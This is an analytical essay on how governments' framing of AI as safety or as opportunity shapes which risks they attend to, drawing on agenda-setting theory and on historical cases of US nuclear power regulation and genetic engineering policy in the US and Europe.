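# How reframing AI from safety to opportunity changes which risks governments attend to

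## How issues reach government agendas and drop off them

The British government held an AI Safety Summit in November 2023. France called its 2025 summit in the same series the AI Action Summit, and India called its 2026 summit the AI Impact Summit. The names alone do not show whether officials stopped working on safety risks or continued that work under another heading.

In political science, the agenda is the short list of problems to which officials are giving serious attention at a given time. Agenda setting is the contest over which problems get onto that list and which drop off it. Most of the theory comes from American cases such as nuclear power, crime and smoking, and the main theorists had developed it by the early 1990s, long before governments had substantial AI policies.

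Frontier risks have an uncertain place on government agendas. These are severe harms from the most capable general-purpose AI models, meaning help with cyber or biological attacks, and loss of human control. A minister who talks about those models has to pick a frame, a way of describing an issue that stresses some aspects and leaves others out. In a safety frame, AI is mainly a hazard that governments must control. In an opportunity frame it is a source of growth and advantage, and in a security frame it is a matter of national defence and crime. All three descriptions can be true at once, which is part of why governments can move between them so easily.

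### Attention, images and monopolies

Officials cannot think about everything at once. Herbert Simon, the social scientist behind the idea of bounded rationality (people decide with limited time, attention and information), observed that a person gives conscious attention to one thing at a time, whereas an organisation can divide up many issues and handle them in parallel. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, apply this to governments. Most issues, most of the time, sit with a small community of specialists, made up of the responsible civil servants, the legislators on the relevant committee and the interest groups that follow the subject. Thousands of these communities can work at the same time, but a president or a full legislature takes up big issues one or a few at a time. Large policy changes tend to come when an issue moves up from the specialists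 to that level, though even then reforms often fail at the decision stage.

Which issues move up the agenda depends heavily on issue definition, which means settling what kind of problem something is and therefore who should deal with it and how. Baumgartner and Jones recall in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics* that when Congress considered permanent normal trade relations with China in 2000, advocates variously told members that the question was about labour standards, the environment, human rights, nuclear proliferation or the powers of the presidency. Members cannot weigh all of these at once, so they attend to one or two. If a neglected aspect gains attention, they may vote differently without having changed their minds about anything. Berry, Baumgartner and colleagues (2007), in *Washington*, borrow an example from the political scientist Bryan Jones. The House of Representatives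 endorsed the superconducting supercollider, a giant physics machine, in 1991 and voted against it a year later. Members thought no worse of the physics but had become more worried about the budget deficit.

A policy image is the mix of facts and feelings, positive or negative, through which people commonly understand a policy. A venue is a body with authority to decide on an issue, such as a ministry, court, legislature, summit or international organisation. A policy monopoly exists when a small group of bodies controls an issue and a favourable image protects that control. *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2010), the second edition of the 1993 book that founded this line of research, explains that rules of access keep outsiders away from decisions, while the image is so agreeable that they have no wish to take part. The best images invoke things that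 no serious politician can oppose, and the book's examples include progress, economic growth and independence from foreign domination. Framing AI as an opportunity appeals to the same goals, which is a reason to treat the frame as more than rhetoric.

Cairney (2011), in *Punctuated Equilibrium*, adds that insiders can claim the problem is largely solved and only implementation remains, or present it as too technical for anyone else to contribute usefully. Critics who lose under these conditions typically turn to venue shopping, which means taking the issue to a friendlier venue, such as a court, another committee or a different level of government. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, a review of the field for the Brookings Institution, draws on work by Sarah Pralle to note that groups also choose venues to build up their own organisation, or simply to try them out.

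### Small adjustments and sudden bursts

Pressure for change inside a policy monopoly tends to cancel itself out. Baumgartner and Jones call this negative feedback and compare it to a thermostat, which turns up the heat as the room gets colder. When a group complains that a programme is unsafe or unfair, the complaint goes to the body that runs it, whose members share the favourable image of the programme. They make a small concession, which satisfies enough of the complainers that the rest find it hard to keep going. Next year's policy then looks much like this year's, without anyone having to conspire to block change.

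In positive feedback, each change makes the next one more likely. The process usually begins with a rival image of an issue. For example, critics might persuade some people outside the circle that controls a programme to see it as a source of pollution, when everyone had seen it as economic progress. Officials who deal with pollution then have a reason to claim a say in the programme, which they had not wanted before. They hold a hearing, or a judge takes a case, and reporters cover it. The coverage spreads the new image to more people, including officials in other bodies, who also start to claim a say. Imitation speeds this up, since politicians watch one another and like to back causes that seem to be winning. After a few rounds the original circle has lost control of the issue, though its members may not have changed their opinions. Baumgartner and Jones (1991), in *Agenda Dynamics and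 Policy Subsystems*, call this outcome subsystem collapse and note that it can happen to different degrees.

Policy generally changes through long periods of small adjustments, interrupted by short bursts of large change. This pattern is called punctuated equilibrium, a term taken from the palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould, who saw something similar in the fossil record. American crime policy went through such a burst in the late 1960s. Press coverage, public worry and congressional hearings on crime all rose together, Congress passed the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Afterwards, according to Baumgartner and colleagues, the three measures of attention stopped moving together and the subject returned to specialists.

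An issue can drop off the agenda at the top of government because a war or recession has crowded it out, because insiders have persuaded everyone that it is solved, or because Congress has set up an agency to handle it, in which case more people may be working on it than ever. People easily misread the change because a president's speeches look the same in all three cases.

Positive feedback can also benefit an industry. In *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, the proposal for their book, Baumgartner and Jones (1991) distinguish waves of criticism from waves of enthusiasm. During a wave of enthusiasm, governments build institutions to promote a new activity, often without serious opposition. They also hold that every policy has several competing images but that public attention settles on one at a time. If both ideas are right, a government can give AI far more attention than before while giving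 frontier risks less.

Some bursts follow a focusing event, a sudden, visible and harmful event that draws attention to a problem. John Kingdon's 1984 book on agendas, the other founding work in the field, treated such events as one way of opening a policy window, a short period in which a recognised problem, a workable proposal and a favourable political mood come together. Thomas Birkland later found that focusing events do not open windows automatically. According to Signé's summary of his work, much depends on whether the public already cared about the subject, how clear the causes and harms are, and whether organised groups are ready to use the event. Similar accidents can transform one field and go almost unnoticed in another. Small changes can also build up for years until they set off a burst without any accident.

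### The American nuclear power case

Baumgartner and Jones built much of the theory on civilian nuclear power in the United States, where a policy monopoly rose and fell within about 25 years. Until 1953 the only proven use of nuclear technology was in weapons. President Eisenhower then gave his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations, promising that "peaceful power from atomic energy is no dream of the future". *Spinning the Bomb*, an entry in SourceWatch, a wiki critical of public relations, traces a long campaign to change the technology's image back to that speech. The campaign worked, and by 1955, according to Baumgartner and Jones, Americans were convinced that reactors would make electricity "too cheap to meter".

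Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act in 1954 to let private companies develop reactors. For the next decade and a half, a closed group controlled nuclear policy. *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson, 2022) identifies its members as the electric utilities, the Atomic Energy Commission and Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The commission's job was to promote nuclear power. According to J. Samuel Walker, a historian for the nuclear regulators, it was also the agency primarily responsible for protecting the public from nuclear hazards, so citizens had to take safety concerns to the agency that promoted the industry.

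Opposition to nuclear power began locally. In the early 1960s residents fought proposed reactors at Bodega Bay in northern California and at Ravenswood in New York City, and in both places the utility gave up after the Atomic Energy Commission's staff indicated that a licence was unlikely. Despite winning, the opponents came away convinced that the commission was secretive and played down real dangers, and they formed networks that outlasted the two disputes. Their complaint had also widened from whether a given plant was safe to who got to decide, and a leading Californian activist spoke of the "tyranny of scientific priesthood". By about 1968 formal interventions against reactor licences had become the norm.

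In July 1971 a federal appeals court agreed with local opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland that the commission was failing to comply with the new National Environmental Policy Act. The court required the commission to write its own environmental impact statements, covering more than radiation, instead of relying on reports from the utilities and reviews by other agencies. Reactor licensing stopped for 18 months. The commission chose not to appeal further, partly because President Nixon had just replaced its long-serving chairman, a chemist from the Manhattan Project, with the economist James Schlesinger. That autumn, Schlesinger told an industry audience that the commission "exists to serve the public interest".

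Other venues soon followed. In January 1972, after criticism from the Union of Concerned Scientists, the commission opened hearings on the emergency systems that keep a reactor core cool in an accident. Three states, the four big reactor manufacturers and an alliance of sixty campaigning groups took part in the hearings, which ran for eighteen months and produced over 20,000 pages of testimony. Activists accused the commission of silencing doubters on its own staff, the national press took notice, and the commission's credibility suffered. State governments, especially liberal ones, began to intervene in federal licensing cases. Congress broke up the commission and gave its safety duties to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which opened in 1975. In 1977 Congress abolished the Joint Committee and gave the subject to committees with fewer industry supporters. Lichter, a political scientist,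 wrote in 1983 that congressional and regulatory hearings had multiplied and grown sharper as public opinion soured.

All but the last of these developments came before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, which most people remember as the turning point. Benson reports that many scholars put it about a decade earlier. The accident did pause licensing until February 1980. It also happened when the public was already worried and organised groups were ready to act, conditions in which Birkland would expect an event to matter. By the 1980s no utility was proposing a new plant, and many were abandoning half-built reactors.

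Whether the tone or the venues moved first is harder to say than the tidy version of the theory would suggest. Baumgartner and colleagues tell it with the image first: opponents raised the spectre of danger and environmental damage, and the monopoly began to collapse. The dates bear them out as far as the people closest to the fight are concerned, because the hostile image was in circulation at Bodega Bay, and interventions were routine, years before the court ruled. The licensing record fits too. Benson finds that a construction permit took 14 months on average when the commission issued it before the Calvert Cliffs ruling, and 33 months when the utility applied after it, but reviews had already begun to lengthen in the late 1960s. (Applications pending when the court ruled averaged 40 months. That figure overstates the ruling's effect, since slow applications were the likeliest to be still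 pending.)

The order looks different for the national press, whose coverage followed an event in a venue, the cooling hearings. Baumgartner and Jones coded decades of magazine and newspaper articles alongside congressional hearings and did not claim a fixed sequence. *A Failure to Communicate* (Wolfe, Jones and Baumgartner, 2013) cites their 1993 book for the point that media attention sometimes leads government attention and sometimes trails it, and treats the press more as an amplifier than a first cause. The best answer for nuclear power is therefore that a minority's image of it changed first, the venues second, and the general public's image during and after the change of venues.

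### Testing for punctuations

A single history can illustrate the theory but not test it, because a reader looking for a lull and a burst can find them in almost any history. Baumgartner, Jones and their colleagues devised a test that requires many yearly changes in attention or spending. *Policy Entrepreneurship and Policy Change* (Shockley, 2017) lists the records they use: congressional hearings, public laws, the federal budget, and articles in *The New York Times* and the *Congressional Quarterly Almanac*.

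If officials responded to each piece of news in proportion, the yearly changes would be the sum of many small independent pushes and would roughly follow a bell curve. If they ignore most news and then overreact to some of it, more of the changes will be close to zero or very large, and fewer will be of middling size, than in a bell curve.

Over twenty years, an invented agency's budget grows by 1 per cent in nine years, shrinks by 1 per cent in nine, grows by 12 per cent in one and shrinks by 12 per cent in one. The average change is zero, and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is about 3.9 points. If the changes followed a bell curve with that average and spread, about 4 of the 20 years would fall within one point of zero, about 15 would have changes of between one and eight points in either direction, and a change of 12 points or more would occur about once in 460 years.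 The agency instead has 18 years within one point of zero, none between one and eight points, and two changes of 12 points in twenty years.

Statisticians summarise this in one number, kurtosis. It is the mean of the fourth powers of each change's distance from the average, divided by the square of the variance (the mean of the squared distances). A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. The invented agency's is 2,074.5 divided by 15.3 squared, or about 8.9. Nearly all of that comes from the two extreme years, and without them the figure would be 1. Because a couple of years can change the result so much, researchers pool many programmes over many decades before they trust it.

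The AI summits cannot supply such data. Governments held four from 2023 to 2026, which gives only three changes between summits. Even if someone scored every summit on its attention to safety, the kurtosis of those three changes would be exactly 1.5, unless all three were equal. A fifth summit would add a fourth change, but the kurtosis of four numbers can never exceed 2.33, which is still below the bell curve's 3. The test would therefore miss even a huge punctuation. That leaves the slower work of following individual cases and comparing them.

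Even with ample data, the shape of the distribution does not identify its cause. Shockley complains that the theory describes how policy changes far better than it explains why, much as Gould and Eldredge described a pattern in the fossils without proposing a new mechanism of evolution. That seems a fair reading of the statistics but a bit harsh on the historical work, where image and venue do serve as a mechanism, though one that is hard to identify in any given case.

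### Cause or symptom

One objection to this account is that reframing may be a symptom of other changes rather than the cause of new policy. When an industry grows or a new party takes office, politicians may describe an issue in words that suit what they already meant to do. If AI companies promise a country large investments and its ministers start talking about opportunity instead of danger, the promised money may have changed both the speeches and the policy. In that case, talking about danger again would not change the policy.

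Nivola, in a paper for Ifri, a French institute of international relations, argues that economics explains the nuclear power industry's troubles more than politics does. In Benson's account, utilities in the 1980s had ample economic reasons to abandon reactors, including high real interest rates, falling forecasts of demand and construction costs far over budget. Opponents also lost most of their arguments against construction permits. In a 1979 study on which Benson builds, Linda Cohen found that hearing officers rejected or set aside 89 of 103 substantive objections. One anti-nuclear lawyer later compared his own side to gnats around a giant's head.

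Yet the objections did have an effect. Cohen compared plants under review in the same year, which rules out the general trend towards longer reviews as the cause, and found that hearings with objections about accident safety lasted about 11 months longer. She attributed the delay to the regulators' own uncertainty about whether reactors were safe. On that view, opponents succeeded when they raised a real problem and gained very little from procedural manoeuvres.

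Berry and colleagues studied how often reframing happens. Scholars usually study frames that caught on, so nobody knew how many attempts fail. The team drew a random sample of 98 issues that Washington lobbyists were working on, interviewed 315 advocates and officials about the arguments being made, and followed up 18 to 24 months later. The terms of debate had shifted on four issues, and on three of those only partly. The single complete reframing concerned an old tax on telephone bills, which phone companies had been pressing Congress to abolish. That debate changed because the economy weakened and legislators became reluctant to give up $5 billion a year in revenue, not because of anyone's rhetoric.

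This is strong evidence against the idea that a clever phrase can turn an issue around, but it applies less directly to AI. Two years is short compared with the twenty that the nuclear image took to reverse. Most of the sampled issues were well along in the legislative process, and the study deliberately excludes how issues are first framed, whereas frontier AI was new to most governments in 2023. The lobbyists also faced organised opponents who fought every attempt to change how the issue was framed, while a government that hosts a summit chooses the title itself.

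In some cases a new frame does seem to have changed the outcome. Berry and colleagues retell an example from the political scientist William Riker. Senator Warren Magnuson wanted to keep the Pentagon from shipping nerve gas from Okinawa to the United States, but lacked the votes to win by arguing that the gas was dangerous. He argued instead that the Nixon administration had ignored the Senate's right to a say, and he won, although neither the danger of the gas nor the senators' constituents had changed. Frames and existing priorities may also work together, with legislators picking up the frames that suit priorities they already have. In research on AI and the US Congress that Signé reviews, Schiff found that public discussion on social media influenced legislators' attention when it was about AI's economic side, but not when it was about ethics.

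The order of events is the easiest thing to check. If a government cut a safety body's staff or dropped a bill before its ministers changed their vocabulary, the new vocabulary was not the cause. The reverse order is weaker evidence that the vocabulary was the cause, because officials who have already decided on a change often give speeches to build support for it first.

A change of minister can help show whether a frame itself affected policy. If the frame only expressed the minister's interests, a successor with different interests should drop it, and policy should drift back. If the frame led to new bodies with their own staff and duties, the change should last. This test works only if the interests leave with the minister. If the same companies lobby the successor for the same things, the policy's persistence isn't evidence either way.

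The best evidence, when it is available, comes from comparison with places that did not reframe the issue. Japan and France had nuclear industries in the same decades as the United States. Benson cites work by Cohen, McCubbins and Rosenbluth that explains why the American conflict was fiercer than the Japanese one by the number of points in the American system at which opponents could block a decision. France kept building reactors through the 1970s and 1980s and came to draw about three quarters of its electricity from them. Neither the economics of reactors nor fear of them can therefore fully explain the American outcome. A hostile image of nuclear power could affect policy only if courts, states and rival committees could act on it. This comparison is harder to make with AI because governments that attend the same summits copy one another, and a country untouched by the new language may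 be hard to find.

### Words, institutions and rules

People who disagree about whether a government still takes a risk seriously are often looking at different kinds of attention. Attention in words is what officials say and write, such as summit titles, communiqués and ministers' speeches. Attention in institutions is what staffed bodies work on, which shows in their budgets, mandates, hiring and published work. Attention in rules is what commitments or laws require, which shows in duties, deadlines and penalties, and in whether anyone enforces them. A voluntary pledge counts as attention in rules if it commits a company or a state to something definite, and as attention in words if it only expresses concern.

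These levels move at different speeds. In an essay published alongside the review by Baumgartner and colleagues, Jones, Larsen-Price and Wilkerson show that policy follows the public's priorities most closely where institutional friction is low, meaning that procedures and required consents put up little resistance to a decision. A minister can change a speech in an afternoon, but reorganising an agency takes months and passing a statute requires a majority. Speeches should therefore change first and most, with rules lagging behind, and a government can talk about catastrophe for a year without employing anyone to prevent it. The same friction makes existing rules hard to remove, so a safety law can stay in force even when every government speech presents AI as an opportunity.

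Rules are also the level closest to actual harm. Benson finds that a 1 per cent longer review for an operating licence was associated with about 0.4 per cent fewer reported safety incidents during operation, after allowing for the reactor's age and design, though he does not claim to have shown that the scrutiny caused the improvement. In the 1980s, American activists turned from reactors to the Reagan administration's nuclear weapons, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission remained. So did the cooling standards of the early 1970s, which its predecessor had, unusually, applied to reactors that were already licensed.

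## Genetic engineering: from laboratory hazard to competitive industry in the United States, and the reverse in Europe

Genetic engineering in the United States was first seen as a hazard and later as a promise, the reverse of what happened with nuclear power. The scientists who invented it were the first to call it dangerous, but little more than a decade later the White House was describing it as an industry of the future. Western European governments at first thought existing law was sufficient. They passed a special law in 1990, and from late 1998 they approved no new genetically modified organisms for more than five years.

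### The scientists' own warning

In the early 1970s biologists learnt to join DNA from different organisms and copy the resulting recombinant DNA inside bacteria. The usual host was *E. coli*, some strains of which live in the human gut. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The signatories admitted relying on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk". They also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee.

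An international meeting followed in February 1975 at Asilomar in California. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recorded the participants' agreement that most of the work should go ahead, with containment that matched the estimated risk. There would be four levels, ranging from wearing laboratory coats and not eating at the bench to working behind air locks and showering on the way out. Using weakened bacteria that could barely live outside a laboratory would add a further barrier. A few experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, should wait because no existing facility was safe enough. The statement also warned that, in the longer term, serious problems might come from large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture, and it called for research on how modified organisms survive in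 nature before anyone tried such uses.

Asilomar also largely settled who would decide. According to *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate* (Nisbet and Huge, 2006), the scientists feared that Congress would legislate and asked instead for oversight by the NIH, with other scientists reviewing proposals. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that they were making public policy in private. His bill for a commission to study new biomedical science passed the Senate in May 1976 but died in the House. The NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976.

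### Cambridge and Congress

That same month the dispute reached the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned a special laboratory for the work. After a local weekly ran a cover story on "biohazards at Harvard", the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called a public hearing. MIT's *Hypothetical Risk*, a film of the hearings, shows him asking the Harvard delegation to spell out its abbreviations, because "we don't understand your alphabet". On 7 July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium. It covered only the experiments that the NIH classed as more dangerous, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, a report from the time in a magazine for politically active scientists.

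The Cambridge City Council extended the moratorium by three months and asked a board of citizens for advice. The board heard 75 hours of testimony and deliberated for another 25, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. In January 1977 it concluded unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the federal ones. In February the council made almost all the board's recommendations city law, with Vellucci voting in favour. The ordinance required laboratories to write a manual of procedures and train their staff, and it created a city biohazards committee.

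Like the nuclear critics, the critics of genetic engineering took a safety complaint to a body the experts did not control. In this case, the new body investigated and mostly agreed with the experts. Like them, it also overlooked deliberate misuse. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who took part in the early research, told the Crimson that the debate had been almost entirely about accidents and had ignored misuse such as bioterrorism.

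Congress did less than Cambridge, holding hearings in both chambers but passing no law on recombinant DNA. Spivak, Cohen and Adashi (2017), in *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context*, counted 14 bills on the subject between the release of the guidelines and the end of 1978. A House bill would have extended the NIH's safety requirements to privately funded laboratories, which the guidelines did not cover. Zimmerman, in *The Recombinant DNA Act*, a note for the House health subcommittee, described it as a two-year interim measure. Kennedy's Senate bill was tougher. According to *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, a hostile article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, it included a federal licensing commission, teams of inspectors and fines of up to $10,000 a day.

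Scientists lobbied against the strictest of these provisions. Sullivan's *Legislative the Laboratories*, a press report on the Kennedy bill, noted the irony that several of them had first raised the alarm. New findings had since convinced them that the work was safe. Universities also wanted a federal law that would override local rules like Cambridge's. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reports that Harvard withdrew its support from one House bill when an amendment softened the language on federal standards. Spivak and colleagues suggest that legislators may also have not understood the science, or may have seen too much promise in it to want to interfere, since by 1978 researchers had used the technique to make human insulin.

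The bills failed before competitiveness became the main theme of American biotechnology policy, so that theme cannot have caused their failure. New evidence was part of the reason, and it is sensible for a legislature to pay less attention to a risk that looks smaller. But the reassuring findings were about research. They did not resolve the Asilomar participants' question about agriculture and industry, which no congressional committee was pressing by then.

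### The turn to competitiveness

In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that companies could patent the products of biotechnology, and investment followed. In 1984 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) compared the American industry with those of Japan and four European countries. The abstract of its report, *Commercial biotechnology*, describes continued American leadership as "not assured". OTA listed health, safety and environmental regulation among ten factors likely to affect a country's competitive position, alongside staff training and intellectual property law. It thus treated regulation as something that could weaken a country's industry if it was too strict. Richard Mahoney of Monsanto made a similar argument in a National Academies book on biotechnology, warning that regulatory delay could make American farmers buy their engineered seed from Japan or Europe.

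Meanwhile, companies and universities wanted to test modified organisms outdoors, and it was unclear who had authority over the tests. The NIH had allowed some field trials. Opponents sued, Californians held local protests, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) claimed jurisdiction and a House committee held hearings. In the spring of 1984 the White House set up a cabinet working group. The Christian Science Monitor's *Biotech companies 'flash a thumbs-up' on US guidelines* attributes the group's speed to a wish not to hamper a future multibillion-dollar industry.

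President Reagan approved the Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology in June 1986. Under it, three agencies would apply their existing laws, with no new statute. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would regulate modified foods such as tomatoes, the EPA would regulate crops that made their own insecticide, since it already regulated pesticides, and the Department of Agriculture would oversee field trials. Officials would judge a product by its characteristics, not by how it was made. The underlying idea, substantial equivalence, is that a modified food needs no special treatment if it is like the ordinary one in the ways that matter for safety.

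The government still talked about safety. The White House (1986) statement announcing the Framework called it a policy "for ensuring the safety of biotechnology research and products", then immediately described biotechnology's future as "a major industrial force". According to Nisbet and Huge, the administration also had a motive that the statement left out, a fear that Congress would pass a special biotechnology law. The scientists at Asilomar had worried about the same thing eleven years earlier. Industry welcomed the Framework, while a critic in the Monitor's report called the new rules rubber stamps.

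### Which risks kept a venue

Agencies still handled short-term dangers to health and the environment, so an activist with evidence that a modified food was toxic could take it to them. Other concerns no longer had a regulatory venue. When the FDA reviewed a bioengineered hormone that makes cows give more milk, it decided that it could not consider social and economic effects in approving or labelling products. It approved the milk in 1993 without a special label. That decision set the precedent for crops. The FDA's 1992 rules on modified foods did not require companies to get approval before selling them, and the Department of Agriculture reduced its requirement for field trials to advance notice. Nisbet and Huge conclude that regulation also left out uncertainty about long-term effects on health and the environment, so the Framework excluded some physical risks as well as social and economic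 ones.

The hardest test of this arrangement came in 2000. Regulators had approved StarLink, a modified maize, only for animal feed, because it contained a protein that might cause allergies in people. Larry Bohlen, an environmental campaigner, suspected that it had got into human food. A laboratory found StarLink in taco shells he sent it, and he took the result to a *Washington Post* reporter. Kraft recalled the shells within days, and other companies recalled millions of packages. Aventis, StarLink's developer, lost an estimated $100 million. In December reporters learnt that the EPA had known of contamination as early as 1997.

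This was close to an ideal focusing event for campaigners, with a clear cause, an embarrassed regulator and organised groups ready to use it. But Nisbet and Huge found that regulatory change was incremental at most. Polls showed little public concern, and the disputed presidential election soon displaced the story in the news. Every year up to 2005, Dennis Kucinich, a Democratic congressman, introduced bills to require labels and more testing, all of which failed.

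### What hearings and newspapers show about cause

The most useful American evidence on venues is Sheingate's (2006) comparison of congressional hearings on different biotechnology products, in *Promotion Versus Precaution*. The kinds of committee that held the hearings, the attention they gave to risks and benefits, and the interest groups that took part all came to differ by product. American policy promoted modified crops commercially but took a precautionary approach to stem cells and cloning. In a later example of this contrast, described by Spivak and colleagues, President Obama signed a spending law in December 2015 with a clause that stopped the FDA from even considering applications to alter the human germ line, the genes that people pass to their children. Congress had passed none of 14 bills in the 1970s, but this time it acted while the national debate was still going on.

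Because Sheingate compared products within one political system, a general American trust in technology or dislike of regulation can't easily explain his result. It is less clear whether the definition of the issue or the venue came first. Committees choose their own hearings and witnesses, so an agriculture committee that hears mostly about benefits may have called witnesses it already agreed with. Embryos also raise moral objections that maize does not, however they are framed. The hearings are good evidence that an issue's definition and venue change together, but weaker evidence that reframing crops would have changed which committees handled them.

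In *Biotechnology and the American Media*, Nisbet and Lewenstein (2002) coded biotechnology coverage in *The New York Times* and *Newsweek* from 1970 to 1999. According to Nisbet and Huge's account of the results, early coverage was sparse and positive, and the national press largely ignored the 1986 Framework. The cloned sheep Dolly caused a sensation in 1997, but the articles were about human cloning and had little effect on the debate over crops.

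In a follow-up study of modified crops alone, Nisbet and Huge read 767 articles published in the *Times* and the *Post* from 1978 to 2004. They scored each article on nine frames, with 0 for absent, 1 for present and 2 for dominant, and averaged the scores by period. From 1980 to 1987, details of policy and regulation averaged 1.48 and ethics averaged 0.02. Market prospects peaked at 1.21 in 1995–97, as Monsanto's share price soared. Stem cell coverage in the same two papers averaged 0.62 for ethics and 1.02 for political conflict. The two papers ran few articles on modified crops throughout, with 31 in 1987 and fewer than 20 in most years of the 1990s. Even in 2000, the year of StarLink, they ran 155, compared with 324 on the Human Genome Project and more than 1,000 on the presidential election.

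Nisbet and Huge argue that dry, technical frames kept political reporters away, which kept the public out and so protected the agencies' control. Most of their figures fit this argument, but scientific uncertainty, which they class as a dramatic frame, averaged 1.17 in 1980–87, when the agencies secured that control. Articles from those years usually mentioned scientists' doubts, but very few were published. The low volume of coverage seems to matter more than its tone, and it may be an effect of the venue, because an agency applying old statutes gives reporters little to write about. Coverage fell after the Framework, as one would expect if the venue affected coverage, but figures for one issue over six periods can't rule out that coverage affected the venue.

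### Europe writes a separate law

In the early 1980s, European officials leaned toward the American approach. Skogstad (2011), in *Constructing a Transnational Policy Paradigm in the European Union*, describes how scientists, companies, several governments and the officials then responsible in the European Commission, which proposes EU law, saw no need for special rules. Then Denmark and Germany began to regulate biotechnology on their own. Different national rules threatened the single market that governments had promised to complete, so the EU needed common rules.

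The European Commission gave responsibility for the rules to its Environment Directorate. Officials there linked precaution to the market, arguing that the public mistrusted genetic engineering and that European companies would succeed only under a common framework. Other bodies involved also favoured precaution. A 1987 European Parliament report stressed special risks, and a five-year ban on selling certain products failed in the Parliament by a single vote. The companies that objected were badly organised. Directive 90/220, passed in 1990, required a separate assessment of risks to health and the environment before anyone could release or sell a genetically modified organism (GMO). The use of genetic engineering was enough to trigger this assessment, whereas American agencies looked at the product.

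Economic opportunity was therefore part of the argument for Europe's safety law, but within three years it was being used to argue against the law. Jacques Delors, the Commission's president, singled out biotechnology in his White Paper on growth, competitiveness and employment, and a better-organised industry pressed for simpler approvals. In 1997 the EU allowed companies to sell some modified foods without a full risk assessment if the foods were substantially equivalent to existing ones, though it required labels on novel foods. Patterson (1997), in *Regulating biotechnology in the European Union*, thought that a new committee with high-level political backing had largely succeeded in getting the Commission's quarrelling departments to work together, but European Voice (1997), a Brussels newspaper, complained that Europe still had no coherent policy.

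Daviter (2012), in *Framing Biotechnology Policy in the European Union*, traced these disputes over twenty years. He found that how officials defined biotechnology affected turf wars inside the Commission and the rise and decline of the main interest groups, and eventually set off some of the hardest-fought confrontations between EU institutions. In an earlier article, Daviter (2009) concluded that the Commission lost control because the conflict widened and the participants realigned. He drew on the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's idea that the losers of a dispute gain by drawing more people into it.

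Tracing a process in this way can establish the order of events better than counting articles can, but it leaves open how much the frame itself influenced them. Environment officials who called GMOs an environmental risk were also claiming the subject for their department, and they might have made the same claim in other words to serve its interests. The best reason to think the definition mattered independently is that it outlasted the circumstances in which officials adopted it. By the mid-1990s industry had organised and the Commission's leaders were talking about competitiveness, but the directive still required a decision on every organism.

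### Mad cow disease and the moratorium

In March 1996 the British government admitted that BSE, or "mad cow disease", might have passed to people who ate beef. British and EU officials had relied on scientists who said that it could not. A month later the Commission approved a modified soya against the wishes of member states, and in early 1997 it approved a modified maize in the same way. Both approvals were legal and followed the advice of an EU scientific committee that saw no risk. Consumer and environmental groups argued that experts had just been wrong about beef and might be wrong again, and the press reported that scientists disagreed about the crops.

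Austria, Luxembourg, France and Italy banned crops that the EU had approved. The EU approved no new GMOs after October 1998, and in June 1999 environment ministers announced that they would approve none until they had reformed the directive. Governments maintained this de facto moratorium by withholding their votes rather than by passing an EU law.

BSE is better evidence of cause than most events in this field, because it came from cattle feed and not from anything biotechnology companies or their opponents did. What it can prove is limited, because Europeans were already sceptical of modified food and the Commission's decision to override governments was a separate grievance. The beef scandal and the soya approval came a month apart, so nobody can say how the public would have reacted to either one alone.

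Skogstad's interviews with people involved in the negotiations suggest that both sides came to accept labelling as the way out of the dispute. The industry saw that it could not dismiss consumers' worries, and campaigners such as Greenpeace expected shoppers to reject anything with a GMO label, which would have much of the effect of a ban. Under reforms adopted between 2001 and 2004, companies had to trace modified products from farm to shop and monitor their long-term effects, while an independent European Food Safety Authority took over assessing risks. In spring 2004 the EU resumed approvals with a few products.

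By then the dispute had moved to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules suited the American side. Since 1995 they had required a country that restricts food or plants on health grounds to base the restriction on a scientific assessment of risk. The United States, Canada and Argentina brought a case against the EU in 2003. President George W. Bush meanwhile urged European governments to drop their opposition "for the sake of a continent threatened by famine". The EU answered that the science had trouble keeping up with the products. In 2006 the WTO panel ruled against the EU, finding that limited evidence could not justify a long suspension and that national bans contradicted the EU's own assessments. The EU had already rewritten its rules, so the ruling did not cause the reforms, though fear of the case may have hurried them. Some governments kept their bans after the ruling.

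### Why the opportunity frame held in one place only

*The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States* makes it difficult to explain the policy difference by saying that Americans trust technology and Europeans do not, because those attitudes would have had to reverse within about a decade. European policy on GMOs resembles American health and environmental regulation from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s, which was contentious and suspicious of industry. American policy on GMOs resembles the European style of the 1970s, when regulators cooperated with companies and campaigners had little access.

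Farming explains more of the difference between Europe and the United States. Skogstad points to Europe's small farms and growing organic sector, and cites Kurzer and Cooper, who found that opposition was strongest where organic farmers had allied with environmental and consumer groups. American growers were exporting modified crops and stood to lose from any restriction. These interests help explain why the two governments wanted different things, but they explain less well why the Commission, which wanted the industry to grow, could not get its way.

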